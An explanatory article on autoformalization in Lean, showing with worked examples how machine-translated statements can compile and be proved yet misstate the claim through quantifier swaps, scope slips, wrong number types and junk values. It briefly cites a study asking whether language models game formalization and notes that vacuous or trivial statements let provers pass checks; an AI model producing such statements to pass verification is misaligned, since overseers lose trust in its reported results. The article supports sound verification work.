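# Quantifier, domain and type errors in machine-formalized mathematical statements

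## What a formal statement is and what the software checks

Autoformalization is the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language by a program, now usually a language model. The formal language belongs to a proof assistant, software that checks a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows. Once the software accepts a proof, a reader no longer has to trust the person or model that wrote it, but still has to trust the translation. A formal statement can pass every check the software runs and still differ from the claim its author meant, so a valid proof may prove the wrong claim.

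Much of the current work uses Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to its manual, The Lean Language Reference. The current version is Lean 4. Most Lean statements draw on Mathlib, a community library of definitions (such as "prime", "compact" and "continuous") and many proved theorems.

### Origins and present uses

Before language models, people did this work by hand. The formal proof of the four colour theorem took nearly five years and that of the Kepler conjecture more than ten, according to Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, found that a general-purpose model could do some of the translation after seeing a few examples in its prompt. They had Codex, a model trained on computer code, translate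 150 competition problems for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. They read the output themselves and found 38 translations (25.3%) perfectly correct. They also trained a prover, a model that searches for formal proofs, on the proofs it found for machine-translated statements. Its success rate on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%.

That second experiment set the pattern for one of the main uses today, having models translate whole problem collections. Developers do this because provers need far more formal statements than people have written. Weng and colleagues list one training set of 27,503 Lean proofs derived from school and undergraduate competition problems, and another of more than 1.1 million statements that draws partly on translated informal problems. Benchmarks, the fixed problem sets on which developers compare provers, also require translation,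 though people made some of them, such as miniF2F, by hand.

More recently, developers have used autoformalization to back up claimed results. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) mention Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines of Lean. They also mention Meta's announcement in spring 2026 that it had turned 26 textbooks into about 45,000 verified declarations, a claim Lean users soon disputed. OpenAI published Lean files alongside its announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Bastounis and colleagues contest how well those files match the written paper. Few people will read 13 million lines of Lean, so readers of such a result rely on the software's check, and it matters what that check covers.

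### One theorem, taken apart

Here is a sample statement from *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the textbook Theorem Proving in Lean 4, with a name added and the proof removed:

```
theorem exists_smaller (x : Nat) (h : x > 0) : ∃ y, y < x := by
  sorry
```

The word after `theorem` is only a name. It has no effect on what the theorem claims.

The next part, `(x : Nat)`, introduces a variable `x` and gives its type, the natural numbers. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives the rule that "the type of a variable is its domain". Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so if the original said "positive integer", the formal statement needs a further condition to exclude 0.

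In this theorem, `(h : x > 0)` is that condition. It is a hypothesis, or assumption, about `x`, and the label `h` lets a proof refer to it.

The conclusion comes after the colon. The symbol `∃` means "there exists", so `∃ y, y < x` means that some `y` is less than `x`. The proof comes after `:=`, and here it is the placeholder `sorry`. Lean processes a theorem whose proof is `sorry`, with a warning, so users can check a statement before anyone has proved it.

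Read aloud, the whole thing goes: for every natural number x, if x is greater than 0, then there exists a y such that y is less than x. The words "for every" correspond to no symbol in the Lean text. A variable in brackets before the colon carries them implicitly. One can also write them out with the symbol `∀`, moving everything to the right of the colon, and then the theorem becomes

```
theorem exists_smaller : ∀ x : Nat, x > 0 → ∃ y, y < x := by
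  sorry
```

where the arrow reads "if … then". Models produce both layouts. The system in *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), asked for "the sum of two even numbers is even", returned `∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)` under the name `theorem_b2f45cfb951a`, which serves as well as any other name (`ℕ` is another way to write `Nat`).

A proof of a "for all" claim has to work for an arbitrary `x`. A proof of a "there exists" claim has to supply a witness, which *Quantifiers*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes as a value that satisfies the condition, together with a proof that it does. In the sample theorem, the witness can be 0, and the hypothesis `h` is the proof that 0 is less than `x`. Without `h` the theorem would be false, since no natural number is less than 0.

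*Theorems*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean finishes working out the statement before it starts on the proof, so that a change to the proof cannot accidentally change the statement. For the same reason, a proof cannot correct a wrong statement.

### Three questions about a model's output

Suppose a language model has turned an English sentence into a Lean statement. One can ask:

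1. Does the elaborator accept it?
2. Does it have a proof that the kernel accepts?
3. Does it make the claim that the English sentence was supposed to make?

The elaborator is the part of Lean that turns what a user typed into a fully explicit expression. It fills in details that users leave out. The sample theorem gives no type for `y`, for example, and the elaborator infers that `y` must be a natural number because the statement compares it with `x`. It also chooses the meaning of overloaded symbols such as `+` and inserts conversions between number types where a formula needs them. If no reading fits, for example because a formula adds a number to a proposition, the elaborator reports an error. Researchers write that a statement "compiles" or "type-checks" when the elaborator accepts it without an error.

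The kernel is a much smaller program. *Elaboration and Compilation*, in The Lean Language Reference, describes it as a type checker for Lean's core logic, written in C++, with independent reimplementations in Rust and in Lean itself. Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an object has the claimed type. Elaborators and proof-writing tools are large and complicated and may contain bugs, but people put so much confidence in Lean proofs because whatever these tools produce must pass the kernel's check.

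The last question is about faithfulness. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the claim that the informal statement was meant to express. A misformalization is a statement that Lean accepts but that is not faithful.

Different programs handle the three questions. The pipeline in *Gödel's Poetry* sends a new statement to a Lean server for the type check, then to a general language model, which is the only step that compares it with the English sentence, and then to a prover. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses only the formal statement after translation. It compiles each statement with `sorry` as the proof, then gives a prover two attempts at the statement and two at its negation. Each statement ends up proved, refuted or undecided. If the English sentence is true, a refutation is evidence of a mistranslation. A proof is harder to interpret, because a mistranslated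 statement can also be true.

### Odd numbers and primes

Bastounis and colleagues give an example that isolates the problem. Take two sentences: there are infinitely many odd numbers, and there are infinitely many primes. In Lean one can put them like this:

```
theorem infinitely_many_odds (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Odd p
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The symbol `∧` means "and". Each line means that for every natural number n, some number p of the required kind is at least n, which is a standard way to express "infinitely many". The line about primes is Mathlib's statement, and *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps* (2025) reprints it with its proof, which takes p to be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1.

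Suppose the task was to translate the sentence about odd numbers, but the model wrote the line about primes. The elaborator accepts the line because `n` and `p` are natural numbers and `Nat.Prime` applies to natural numbers. The kernel accepts Mathlib's proof of it. The result is a verified theorem, but the wrong one. Neither program could detect the error, because the English sentence was not among its inputs. An author may paste the sentence into the file as a comment, but neither check uses comments.

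This example is deliberately crude, and no current model is likely to write "prime" for "odd". Realistic errors are smaller and harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which differ by one hypothesis or by the arrangement of two quantifiers. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only one is faithful to the theorem.

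### More checking of the proof does not help

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question "what does the theorem statement mean", and describes increasingly strict checks for the first. The most basic is a blue double check mark in the editor, which indicates that Lean has elaborated the statement and that the kernel has accepted a proof. The mark can appear even when the proof relies on an earlier result that ends in `sorry`, but a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem exposes such gaps. A stricter check uses lean4checker to run the stored proofs through the kernel again. The strictest uses comparator, which is meant for cases where someone may be cheating. It builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that the theorem proved is the same as the one in a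 trusted file.

Even at the highest level of checking, the manual still lists the assumption that nobody made a mistake when writing the statement in the trusted file. All the extra checks help ensure that the proof proves the formal statement. For this reason, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, shows the kernel as a trust boundary with the translation step outside it.

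A familiar name in a formal statement does not guarantee the familiar meaning either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, points out that it is easy to define a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann hypothesis. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) recounts an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of primes, in Isabelle. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime". The proof went through because any claim about all members of an empty set is true.

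Mathlib's maintainers have checked that the formal statements of a handful of famous results, including Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, are faithful, and anyone claiming one of these results can use the checked statement. For any other result, the Lean community guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim. The expert reads the part before `:=` and compares it with the mathematics, much as the sample theorem was read above. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* notes that there is no obvious criterion for when the formal statement and the mathematics correspond.

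Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can decide in general whether a textbook passage has a faithful formal translation. They construct an infinite family of passages, each defining a number whose existence depends on whether certain polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. No algorithm can decide that for every equation, so none can identify which passages have a faithful translation. This seems a good argument against expecting a perfect translator, but it has no bearing on how often a model mistranslates ordinary exercises, which we can only learn by counting its errors.

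### Four groups of error

Some misformalizations claim less than the original statement (a weakening), and some claim more (a strengthening). Apart from confusing one concept with another, such as odd numbers with primes, most errors have one of four sources.

- Quantifiers: "for all" and "there exists" stand in the wrong order, or one of them governs the wrong part of the formula.
- Number domains and types: a variable ranges over the wrong kind of number, for instance the natural numbers where the source meant the integers.
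- Side conditions: the formal statement leaves out a restriction that the claim depends on, such as that a number is positive or that two points are distinct.
- Lost generality: the formal statement covers only a special case of the original, or only one of its parts.

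## How quantifier order and scope go wrong

"Every guest in the hotel has a key" allows each guest to have a different key, but "there is a key that every guest has" means that they all share one. The sentences differ in the order of "every" and "there is". In Lean, with `R` for any relation between x and y, their forms are `∀ x, ∃ y, R x y` and `∃ y, ∀ x, R x y`. A witness, the value chosen for a "there is" variable, may depend on the variables introduced before it. So `∀ x, ∃ y` lets each x have its own y, while `∃ y, ∀ x` requires a single y that works for every x.

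A shared witness is also a witness for each x separately, so `∃ y, ∀ x` implies `∀ x, ∃ y`. The proof in Lean takes an arbitrary x, unpacks the shared y from the hypothesis and hands it back:

```
example (α β : Type) (R : α → β → Prop)
    (h : ∃ y, ∀ x, R x y) : ∀ x, ∃ y, R x y := by
  intro x
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := h
  exact ⟨y, hy x⟩
```

No general proof runs the other way. So when a model swaps the quantifiers in a conclusion, the direction of the damage is predictable. Writing `∀ ∃` where the source meant `∃ ∀` weakens the claim, and writing `∃ ∀` for `∀ ∃` strengthens it. (In a hypothesis the effect reverses, because a theorem that assumes less claims more.)

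### One swap that is too easy and one that is false

A sequence a of real numbers is bounded above if there is a constant C with a(n) ≤ C for all n. Here is that claim in Lean, followed by the version with its quantifiers swapped:

```
theorem bounded (a : ℕ → ℝ) : ∃ C, ∀ n, a n ≤ C := by
  sorry

theorem bounded_swapped (a : ℕ → ℝ) : ∀ n, ∃ C, a n ≤ C := by
  intro n
  exact ⟨a n, le_refl (a n)⟩
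```

The swapped version can be proved by taking C = a(n) for each n. This works for every sequence, including a(n) = n, which has no upper bound. A real exercise would describe a particular sequence and ask for a proof that it is bounded, but after the swap a prover can succeed without using the description.

Swapping the quantifiers also trivializes the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The theorem is that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for all y. If "for all y" moves to the front, one can take x = y, and the statement holds without continuity or compactness.

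With primes the swap does the opposite damage. "For every n there is a prime p that is at least n" is a true theorem. Swapped, it claims that a single prime is at least as large as every natural number, and Lean can prove that this is false:

```
example : ¬ ∃ p : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  rintro ⟨p, hp⟩
  have h := (hp (p + 1)).1
  omega
```

Whatever p someone proposes, n = p + 1 is larger. (`omega` is a Lean tactic, a small proof-finding program, for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Here it sees that p + 1 ≤ p is impossible.)

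### Continuity, where both orders mean something

In these examples one of the two versions is silly, so an attentive reader would probably notice the error. That isn't always so. A function f is continuous at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(y) lies within ε of f(x) whenever y lies within δ of x. It is uniformly continuous if one δ works at all points x at once. For f(x) = x² the two claims are:

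```
theorem sq_continuous :
    ∀ x : ℝ, ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ),
      ∀ y : ℝ, |y - x| < δ → |y ^ 2 - x ^ 2| < ε

theorem sq_uniformly_continuous :
    ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ),
      ∀ x y : ℝ, |y - x| < δ → |y ^ 2 - x ^ 2| < ε
```

Only the place of x has changed. Take ε = 1. For positive x, the largest δ that works is √(x² + 1) − x, which is about 0.41 at x = 1, 0.05 at x = 10 and 0.005 at x = 100, and tends to zero as x grows. Every x has some δ, so the function is continuous, but no single δ works for all x. Given any δ, let x = 1/δ and y = x + δ/2. Then y is within δ of x, but y² − x² = 1 + δ²/4, which is more than 1.

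So `sq_uniformly_continuous` is false for the real numbers. It would be true on the interval from 0 to 10, because |y² − x²| is at most 20 times |y − x| there, and δ = 0.05 works everywhere for ε = 1. Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about both continuity and uniform continuity, so someone who reads only the Lean text has no reason to suspect that the author meant continuity.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a related swap as their example of a quantifier error, with δ placed before ε. In a definition of continuity at x, this order requires a single δ to work for every ε. Whenever y is within δ of x, the distance between f(y) and f(x) must then be smaller than every positive number, so it is zero and f is constant near x. Under this definition, x² would not be continuous at any point.

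### When the order makes no difference

Two neighbouring "for all"s can change places freely, and so can two neighbouring "there exists"s. Even a `∀` and an `∃` sometimes can. In an appendix that defines their error categories, Ammanamanchi and colleagues illustrate wrong quantifier scope with this pair:

```
∀ x, P x → ∃ y, Q y
∃ y, ∀ x, P x → Q y
```

It looks like a typical swap, but `Q y` does not mention x. Suppose the `∀ x` version holds. If some x satisfies P, then some y satisfies Q, and that y makes the `∃ y` version true. If no x satisfies P, the implication holds for any y whatever, and all one needs is that there is a y to pick. Lean can check the argument:

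```
example {α β : Type} [Nonempty β] (P : α → Prop) (Q : β → Prop)
    (h : ∀ x, P x → ∃ y, Q y) : ∃ y, ∀ x, P x → Q y := by
  by_cases hP : ∃ x, P x
  · obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := hP
    obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := h x hx
    exact ⟨y, fun _ _ => hy⟩
  · obtain ⟨y⟩ := ‹Nonempty β›
    exact ⟨y, fun x hx => (hP ⟨x, hx⟩).elim⟩
```

The other direction always holds, so over a non-empty domain the two formulas are equivalent in classical logic (the proof splits on whether some x satisfies P). A model that wrote one for the other would not have changed the meaning. Q was presumably meant to depend on both variables, and replacing `Q y` with `Q x y` makes the example work.

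Quantifier order matters when the inner formula relates the two variables, though the swapped statement may still be true. In the sample theorem `exists_smaller`, every natural number x greater than 0 has some y below it. If the quantifiers are swapped, a single y must lie below every positive x, and y = 0 does. If x and y must both be positive real numbers, the original is true because y can be half of x, but the swapped statement is false.

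### How scope slips in Lean

A quantifier in Lean applies to everything to its right until an enclosing bracket closes. Variables in brackets before the theorem's colon are universally quantified over the whole theorem. Most scope errors come from forgetting one of these rules.

The easiest slip is to declare as an argument a constant that is only supposed to exist. There is no bracket for "there exists" before the colon, so

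```
theorem bounded_arg (a : ℕ → ℝ) (C : ℝ) : ∀ n, a n ≤ C
```

claims that every sequence stays below every number. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, report an error with the same effect. The source asked for a proof that there exists a positive k for which k·2ⁿ + 1 is composite for every positive n. The formal statement made the claim for all positive k, which fails at k = 1 and n = 1, where the value is 3. The case comes from their manual review of about 2,000 mismatched pairs. Both people and models had written the formal statements in that collection, and the write-up of the case does not name the author.

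Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a variant in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. The source describes the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by a formula in x, u and n, "where u is the substitute for y − 2x". The Lean statement declares u as an arbitrary integer and never connects it with x and y. It also declares n as an argument, although each solution should have its own n. The formula equates x + u√3 with (2 + √3)ⁿ. The left side stays fixed while the right side changes with n, so the equation can't hold for every n. (The source formula was wrong too, with x and u exchanged.)

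In longer files, a theorem's argument can be harder to see because Lean lets users declare a variable once for a whole section. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in Lean hosted by Google DeepMind, shows how one such error was corrected. Erdős Problem 944 asks whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, a graph with a certain property exists. The Lean statement had `∃ (G : SimpleGraph V)`, with the set of vertices `V` declared elsewhere. This made `V` universally quantified before k and r, so the statement asked for suitable graphs on every set of vertices, even a set with one element. The corrected version is `∃ (V : Type u) (G : SimpleGraph V)`.

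Formalizations of yes-or-no questions can also go wrong when a variable is quantified outside the "if and only if". Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into more than one coset, all of different sizes (a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup). An early version took the group `G` as an argument and then stated "such a division exists if and only if *answer*", with *answer* to be replaced by true or false. Since `G` was universal, "true" would have required a division of every group with more than one element. The group with two elements has none, because it splits only into two cosets of one element each, so a positive answer to Erdős's question could not have been proved in that form. The maintainers moved `G` inside an existential and later replaced the "if and only if" notation, partly to avoid such errors.

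#### One x instead of every x

Take the exercise "if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, then f(0) = 0".

```
theorem additive (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x y, f (x + y) = f x + f y) : f 0 = 0

theorem additive_wrong (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x y : ℝ)
    (h : f (x + y) = f x + f y) : f 0 = 0
```

The hypothesis in `additive_wrong` covers only a single pair, x and y. Let f be 1 at 0 and 0 everywhere else, and let x = y = 1. The hypothesis holds, since 0 = 0 + 0, but f(0) is 1.

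Missing brackets cause the same error on the right of the colon. "If every a(n) is 0, then a(1) + a(2) = 0" should be `(∀ n, a n = 0) → a 1 + a 2 = 0`. Without the brackets, the quantifier covers the whole implication, and the formula means that if any term is 0, then a(1) + a(2) = 0. This is false for the sequence a(n) = n, because a(0) = 0 but a(1) + a(2) = 3. In general, `∀ x, (P x → Q)` means "if some x satisfies P, then Q".

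A misplaced bracket can also change what a function applies to. Erdős Problem 1054 asks whether the limit superior of f(n)/n, roughly the largest value that the ratio keeps returning to, is infinite. *Formal Conjectures* prints a repair to a version that had the closing bracket after "= ∞". Lean accepted this, taking the limit superior of the propositions "f(n)/n = ∞", one for each n. The question therefore became whether infinitely many of these ratios are themselves infinite, and none is. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists missing brackets among the causes of 16 unprovable statements in the miniF2F benchmark, though a missing bracket can just as easily cause an arithmetic error.

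#### The wrong connective after a quantifier

"There exists a positive x with P(x)" means that some x is positive *and* satisfies P. With an arrow instead of "and", nearly anything follows:

```
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x > 0 → x ^ 2 = -1 :=
  ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement `∃ x : ℝ, x > 0 → x ^ 2 = -1` is provable in Lean, even though no positive real number has square −1. At x = 0 the condition x > 0 is false, so the implication holds whatever its conclusion. The correct formalization replaces the implication with "and", giving `∃ x : ℝ, x > 0 ∧ x ^ 2 = -1`, which is false. Lean's shorthand `∃ x > 0, P x` expands to the version with "and", so a model that uses it avoids the problem.

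After "for all", a condition on the variable should be attached with an implication, whereas after "there exists" it should be attached with "and". Wang and colleagues give an example from number theory in which the formalizer had to state that n integers are distinct. The correct hypothesis is that for all indices i and j between 1 and n, if i ≠ j then a(i) ≠ a(j). The formal statement instead had "i ≠ j *and* a(i) ≠ a(j)" for all i and j. This fails when i = j = 1, because it would require 1 ≠ 1, so no sequence satisfies the hypothesis and the theorem is vacuously true.

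#### Undeclared and unused names

Lean has a convenience feature, automatic implicit arguments. If a theorem's statement uses a name that nobody has declared, Lean adds it silently as a further argument. As an argument it is universal. Suppose a model types a small c for a capital one:

```
theorem bounded_typo (a : ℕ → ℝ) : ∃ C : ℝ, ∀ n, a n ≤ c
```

Lean adds a real number `c` in front and accepts the line, which now has the same false meaning as `bounded_arg`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that in machine-translated benchmarks, nobody notices such an error until someone tries to prove the statement and finds it trivial or impossible. They recommend `set_option autoImplicit false`, which makes Lean report the undeclared name at once. In one of their examples, a calculus exercise asks for an indefinite integral, and its answer ends in "+ C". Lean's integral sign stands for a definite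 integral, which is a single number, so the formal statement sets that number equal to an expression containing an undeclared C.

In `bounded_typo` the capital `C` is still there, but the formula no longer uses it. An unused variable is harmless on its own, since "for every n, 2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4" (unless the variable ranges over an empty type). But it often means that a condition is missing or that another name has replaced the variable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a checker for unused variables, and they show an olympiad problem formalized with an argument `n` that appears nowhere in the claim.

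### Where the errors start in the English

Quantifiers in mathematical prose do not always appear in their logical order. For example, translating "a(n) ≤ C for all n, where C is a constant" from left to right gives `∀ n, ∃ C`, which makes the statement trivial because C can depend on n. The word "constant" means that C does not vary with n, so `∃ C` must come before `∀ n`, wherever the phrase appears in the sentence.

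Words such as "a" and "any" can change meaning with their position in a sentence. One ProofNet exercise starts from "a group of order 312" and asks for a proof that it "has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p", where p must also divide 312. The "a" before "group" means "every", while the "a" before "normal" means "there is". The phrase "for some prime p" comes after the subgroup, although one has to choose p first. The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss correctly introduces p first but omits the conditions that p is prime and divides 312, so p = 1 is a trivial witness. Similarly, "any" means "every" in "any term is zero" but "at least one" in "if any term is zero".

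Other phrases hide their quantifiers. "Infinitely many n" stands for a `∀ ∃` pattern: there are infinitely many primes if for every number there is a larger prime. Wang and colleagues print a problem that asks for infinitely many sequences of natural numbers whose partial sums satisfy a divisibility condition. Its formal statement requires only one, and the sequence of zeros works because every number divides 0. "For sufficiently large N" stands for `∃ N₀, ∀ N ≥ N₀`, and authors sometimes leave even these words out. In Problem 58 on the mathematician Ben Green's list, A and B are sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, and the question is whether some sum of an element of A and an element of B must be composite. Green meant large N, but *Formal Conjectures* at first included all N ≥ 1. At N = 1 both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the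 formal version could be disproved in one line.

Quantifier errors that certainly came from a model are harder to find. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) draws its list of error types from two earlier studies. Barker-Plummer and colleagues analysed 604,000 incorrect translations into logic by students, and Thatikonda and colleagues classified the errors of language models on deductive reasoning tasks. Wrong scope, such as "(∀x, P) → Q" for "∀x, (P → Q)", comes from both studies, while the entry for confusing ∀ with ∃ cites only the study of models. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025), where a model translates everyday explanations into logic, treats quantifier scope as one of three main classes of error. Its example is an axiom stating that all animals are mammals, and it notes that the intended theorem can still be proved with a false axiom like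 this. This evidence shows that models make these errors when they translate sentences into logic, but none of it concerns mathematics in Lean, and it does not show how often models make them with a textbook exercise.

### What the software would notice

The table goes through the worked examples. "Trying values" means a search for specific numbers or functions that make a statement false.

| Slip | Elaborator | Proof attempt | Trying values |
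|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedness, swapped to `∀ n, ∃ C` | accepts | succeeds in one line | finds nothing, as the statement is true |
| Primes, swapped to `∃ p, ∀ n` | accepts | fails, but the negation has a short proof | cannot settle it |
| Constant made an argument | accepts | fails | finds a counterexample |
| Hypothesis about one x, or brackets missing | accepts | fails | finds a counterexample |
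| Arrow after "there exists" | accepts | succeeds at once | finds nothing |
| Undeclared name | rejects, if automatic implicit arguments are off | fails | finds a counterexample |

The elaborator rarely catches these errors because moving a quantifier usually leaves every type unchanged, but there are exceptions. In the exercise on groups of order 312, the type of the subgroup depends on p, so with automatic implicit arguments off, Lean would reject a statement that introduced the subgroup before p. Lean would also report an error if `bounded_typo` omitted the `: ℝ` after `∃ C`, because it couldn't infer the type of `C`.

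A successful proof attempt helps only if someone looks at the proof. A one-line proof of a supposedly hard exercise is a strong hint that something is wrong, but an automatic pipeline counts it as a success.

Trying values works well for refuting false "for all" claims. The counterexample checker by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tests small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10, so it can easily find the counterexample k = 1, n = 1. A counterexample that involves a function, like the one against `additive_wrong`, is harder to find by listing small numbers. Trying values cannot refute the swapped statement about primes, because a program would have to rule out infinitely many candidates for p. That requires a proof of the negation. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly have provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, try to both prove and disprove the statements in their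 collection. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations.

Some quantifier swaps would pass all of these checks. If a model turned "for every positive natural number there is a smaller natural number" into "some natural number is smaller than every positive one", the new statement would compile, have a proof of about the expected length, and have no counterexample. Only a comparison with the English sentence could show that the claim had changed.

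## How number types, coercions and default values change a claim

A statement can have its quantifiers in the right order and still be wrong because one of them covers the wrong numbers. Compare these two, where `ℤ` is the type of integers and `ℝ` the type of real numbers:

```
theorem int_version (x : ℤ) : 0 ≤ x * (x + 1)
theorem real_version (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x * (x + 1)
```

The claim that x(x + 1) ≥ 0 for every x is true for integers but false for real numbers. The product is negative only when x lies strictly between −1 and 0. No integer lies there, but x = −1/2 does, and it gives −1/4. Moving to a larger number type can also make a false existence claim true. For example, x² = 2 has a real solution but no rational one.

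Shrinking a quantifier's domain weakens a "for all" claim and strengthens a "there exists" claim, and enlarging the domain does the reverse. For example, every integer is a real number, so a property that holds for all real numbers also holds for all integers, and if some integer has the property, then some real number does too. When the quantified claim is a hypothesis, the effects on the full statement are reversed, as they are for quantifier order.

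### Zero among the positive integers

The most ordinary domain error is to write "positive integer" as `ℕ` without excluding 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print an example from FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems. In the source, a sequence has the property that for every positive integer n, the terms a(d) for the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ, and the task is to prove that n divides a(n). The Lean version drops the word "positive":

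```
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

It looks as if the damage should be a strengthening, since the conclusion now covers n = 0 as well. There it claims that 0 divides a(0), which means that a(0) = 0, and the source never said that. But the hypothesis covers 0 too, and that matters more. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the left side is an empty sum, which is 0, while the right side is 2⁰ = 1. The hypothesis contains the equation 0 = 1, and no sequence satisfies it:

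```
example (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False := by
  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

The theorem is vacuously true, so a prover can complete the proof without using the number theory. The repair has to add the condition `0 < n` to both the hypothesis and the conclusion. Adding it only to the hypothesis leaves a(0) unconstrained, which makes the theorem false for a sequence with a(0) = 1.

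### Properties that change with the type

The rule about larger and smaller domains assumes that the property means the same thing in both. With numbers in Lean this often isn't so. Take divisibility. An integer x is divisible by 8 if x = 8c for some integer c. Lean uses the same definition for real numbers, except that c may now be any real number, and c = x/8 always works:

```
example (x : ℝ) : (8 : ℝ) ∣ x := ⟨x / 8, by ring⟩
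```

Evenness also becomes trivial over the reals, because every real number is the sum of two equal real numbers. If a model moves a divisibility problem into the reals, perhaps so that division gives fractions, the resulting theorem no longer expresses the original divisibility claim.

Arithmetic also changes. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean returns 0 when the true answer would be negative. Division drops the remainder. Lean's official documentation page *Natural numbers* therefore gives 5 − 10 = 0 and 10 / 4 = 2. This breaks familiar laws such as a − b + b = a, since 3 − 5 + 5 becomes 0 + 5, which is 5.

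The effect of truncated subtraction depends on the claim. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an exercise about a quantity P = t² − 12t + 180 on days t = 1 to 6, which asks for the day when P = 160. The true values are 169, 160, 153, 148, 145 and 144, so the answer is day 2. The Lean statement declares t as a natural number. Since t² is less than 12t on these days, the subtraction gives 0 and P is 180 each day, so the claim "P = 160 if and only if t = 2" is false.

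Another of their examples is the problem of finding all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The only solution is k = 2, n = 4, where −32 divides 32. The formal statement excludes this solution because it uses natural numbers, for which 49 − 81 is 0, and 0 divides only 0.

Truncation can also make a claim too easy. Nobody needs the identity (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab to prove this:

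```
example (a b : ℕ) : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The expression on the right is a natural number regardless of its form, so it is always at least 0. Because the inequality also holds for the integers, a search for counterexamples finds none.

Integers fix subtraction but not division. A learner, Dau (2025), asked the Lean forum why a calculation beginning (−1/2)² = 1/4 failed. Another user explained that Lean had read it as integer arithmetic, where −1/2 rounds down to −1. The left side is then 1 and the right side 0. (Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe integer division as truncating toward zero, which would give 0 for −1/2. Lean 4 now rounds down when the divisor is positive.)

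The type `Fin 3`, which can index the positions in a three-item list, contains 0, 1 and 2, and its addition wraps around, so 2 + 2 = 1. Suppose a model writes "the sequence a is increasing" as `∀ i : Fin 3, a i < a (i + 1)`. When i = 2, i + 1 is 0, so the hypothesis requires a(0) < a(1) < a(2) < a(0), which is impossible for any sequence.

### Values where mathematics has none

Truncated subtraction is one example of a wider convention. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean and Mathlib assign it a value, which Lean users call a "junk value".

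| Expression | Ordinary mathematics | Lean with Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| remainder of 7 on division by 0 | undefined | 7 |
| √(−4), as a real number | undefined | 0 |
| log(−2), as a real number | undefined | log 2 |
| arcsin 2, as a real number | undefined | π/2 |
| (−8)^(1/3), with a real exponent | −2, if read as a cube root | 1 |
| infimum of the empty set of natural numbers | undefined | 0 |
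| supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers | infinite | 0 |
| integral of 1/x from 0 to 1 | diverges | 0 |
| sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | diverges | 0 |

The values are not all 0 and are easy to misremember. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list 0 for the logarithm of every negative number and for arcsin outside [−1, 1], but Mathlib defines the logarithm of a negative number x as log |x|, and its arcsin is π/2 above 1 and −π/2 below −1. The entry for (−8)^(1/3) comes from Mathlib's formula for negative bases, which multiplies 8^(1/3) = 2 by cos(π/3).

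Default values can create solutions that the source does not have. The equation log x = 0 normally has only the solution x = 1, but in Lean it has three solutions, 1, 0 and −1. The statement "log x = 0 if and only if x = 1" is therefore false in Lean when x ranges over the real numbers. Likewise, √x = 0 holds in Lean for every x ≤ 0.

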